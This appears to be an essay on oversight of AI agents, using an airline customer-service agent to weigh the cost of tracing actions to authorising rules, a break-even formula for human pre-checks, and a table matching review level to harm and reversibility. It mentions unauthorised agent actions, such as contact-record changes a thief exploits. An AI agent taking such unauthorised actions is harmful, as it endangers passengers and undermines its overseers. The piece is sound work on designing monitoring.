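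Rerunning the tests is the easy part, because the 300 planted actions with no governing clause take 37 minutes at 7.4 seconds each, and a script can mark the answers. In avionics, certification costs so much that developers avoid changing a certified product, a related problem that Rempel calls the "Big Freeze". If each new clause takes the airline weeks of rechecking, its staff may put off adding the one that protects the contact record.

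### Why the results may not transfer

Developers in Mäder and Egyed's experiment had to find the right places to change in a large body of unfamiliar code, and links shorten that search. The reviewer of the cancellation has only twelve tool calls to read and must decide whether a rule allowed each one. Links save little searching here, and a wrong link can lead the reviewer to accept an action that no rule allowed.

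Developers may use a link from a requirement to a piece of code every time they change either one, but most links from an agent run will never matter to anybody. Suppose one run in 500 leads to a complaint. Reviewing every link in advance would take 500 × 28 minutes, or 233 hours, for each complaint. If the airline kept only the log and made the links when the complaint arrived, it would need 104 seconds of computing and 28 minutes of review. Faster investigations alone can't justify reviewing every link in advance.

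*The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (2022) also suggests caution. It found that the benefits of linking requirements back to their origins depend strongly on the people, their tasks and the project. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment for agents, which is to give reviewers the same runs with and without links and count the unauthorised actions they catch.

So review has to earn its cost mainly by preventing harm. Checking an action before it happens pays when

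*r* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *r* is the share of such actions that are unauthorised, *d* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, *H* is the harm each one does and *c* is the cost of a check. Two minutes at $40 an hour cost $1.33. If one action in 2,000 is unauthorised and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the check pays only when the harm is above about $3,300. For a $340 refund, it would pay only if more than about one refund in 200 were unauthorised. A stolen phone number could easily cost more than $3,300, and a thief who discovers that the trick works will try it again, which raises *r*.

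A check after the action is worth less, because *H* then covers only the harm the airline can still undo. The formula also leaves out what the airline learns from checking. When a reviewer finds one unauthorised contact change and the airline adds a clause against it, every later passenger benefits. This is a good reason to review a sample even where checking each action would lose money.

### What to trace, and how closely

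The right amount of tracing depends on how much harm an action can do, whether anyone can undo it, how often it happens and how well the airline can predict it. The table includes the programmer's agent from earlier, whose work is mostly exploratory.

| Action | Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Volume | Kind of work | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a departure time | None | Nothing to undo | High | Routine | Log it |
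| Open a passenger's records | Loss of privacy | No | High | Routine | A script checks that the record belongs to the booking; people review a sample |
| Refund a small amount | Small | Usually | High | Routine | Scripts check amount, card and dates first; a model makes the links; people review a blind sample |
| Refund a large amount | Serious | Sometimes | Low | Routine | The same scripts, then a person confirms every link before the refund |
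| Change a contact record | Serious | Not once a thief has the codes | Low | Routine | Block it unless the passenger asked for it; a person confirms every link first |
| Edit code inside a project | Small | Yes, from an earlier version | High | Exploratory | Log it; recover links only if a question comes up |
| Delete a database or publish code | Serious | Often not | Low | Exploratory | Require an explicit instruction and a person's approval |

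Whether to check an action before it runs should depend on how much harm it could do and how easily it can be reversed. Who does the checking depends mostly on volume. At an airline with ten cancellations a day, one person could check every write action in a total of 80 minutes a day, so the airline wouldn't need a linking model. At 1,000 cancellations a day, checking them all would take 17 people.

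The hardest case is high-volume exploratory work that can do serious harm, such as an agent repairing live servers all night. Its owner can't write the governing clauses in advance, and a person can't approve every step. Tracing doesn't solve this, so the owner would do better to restrict what the agent can reach, for example by having it work on a copy of the server until a person approves the finished repair.
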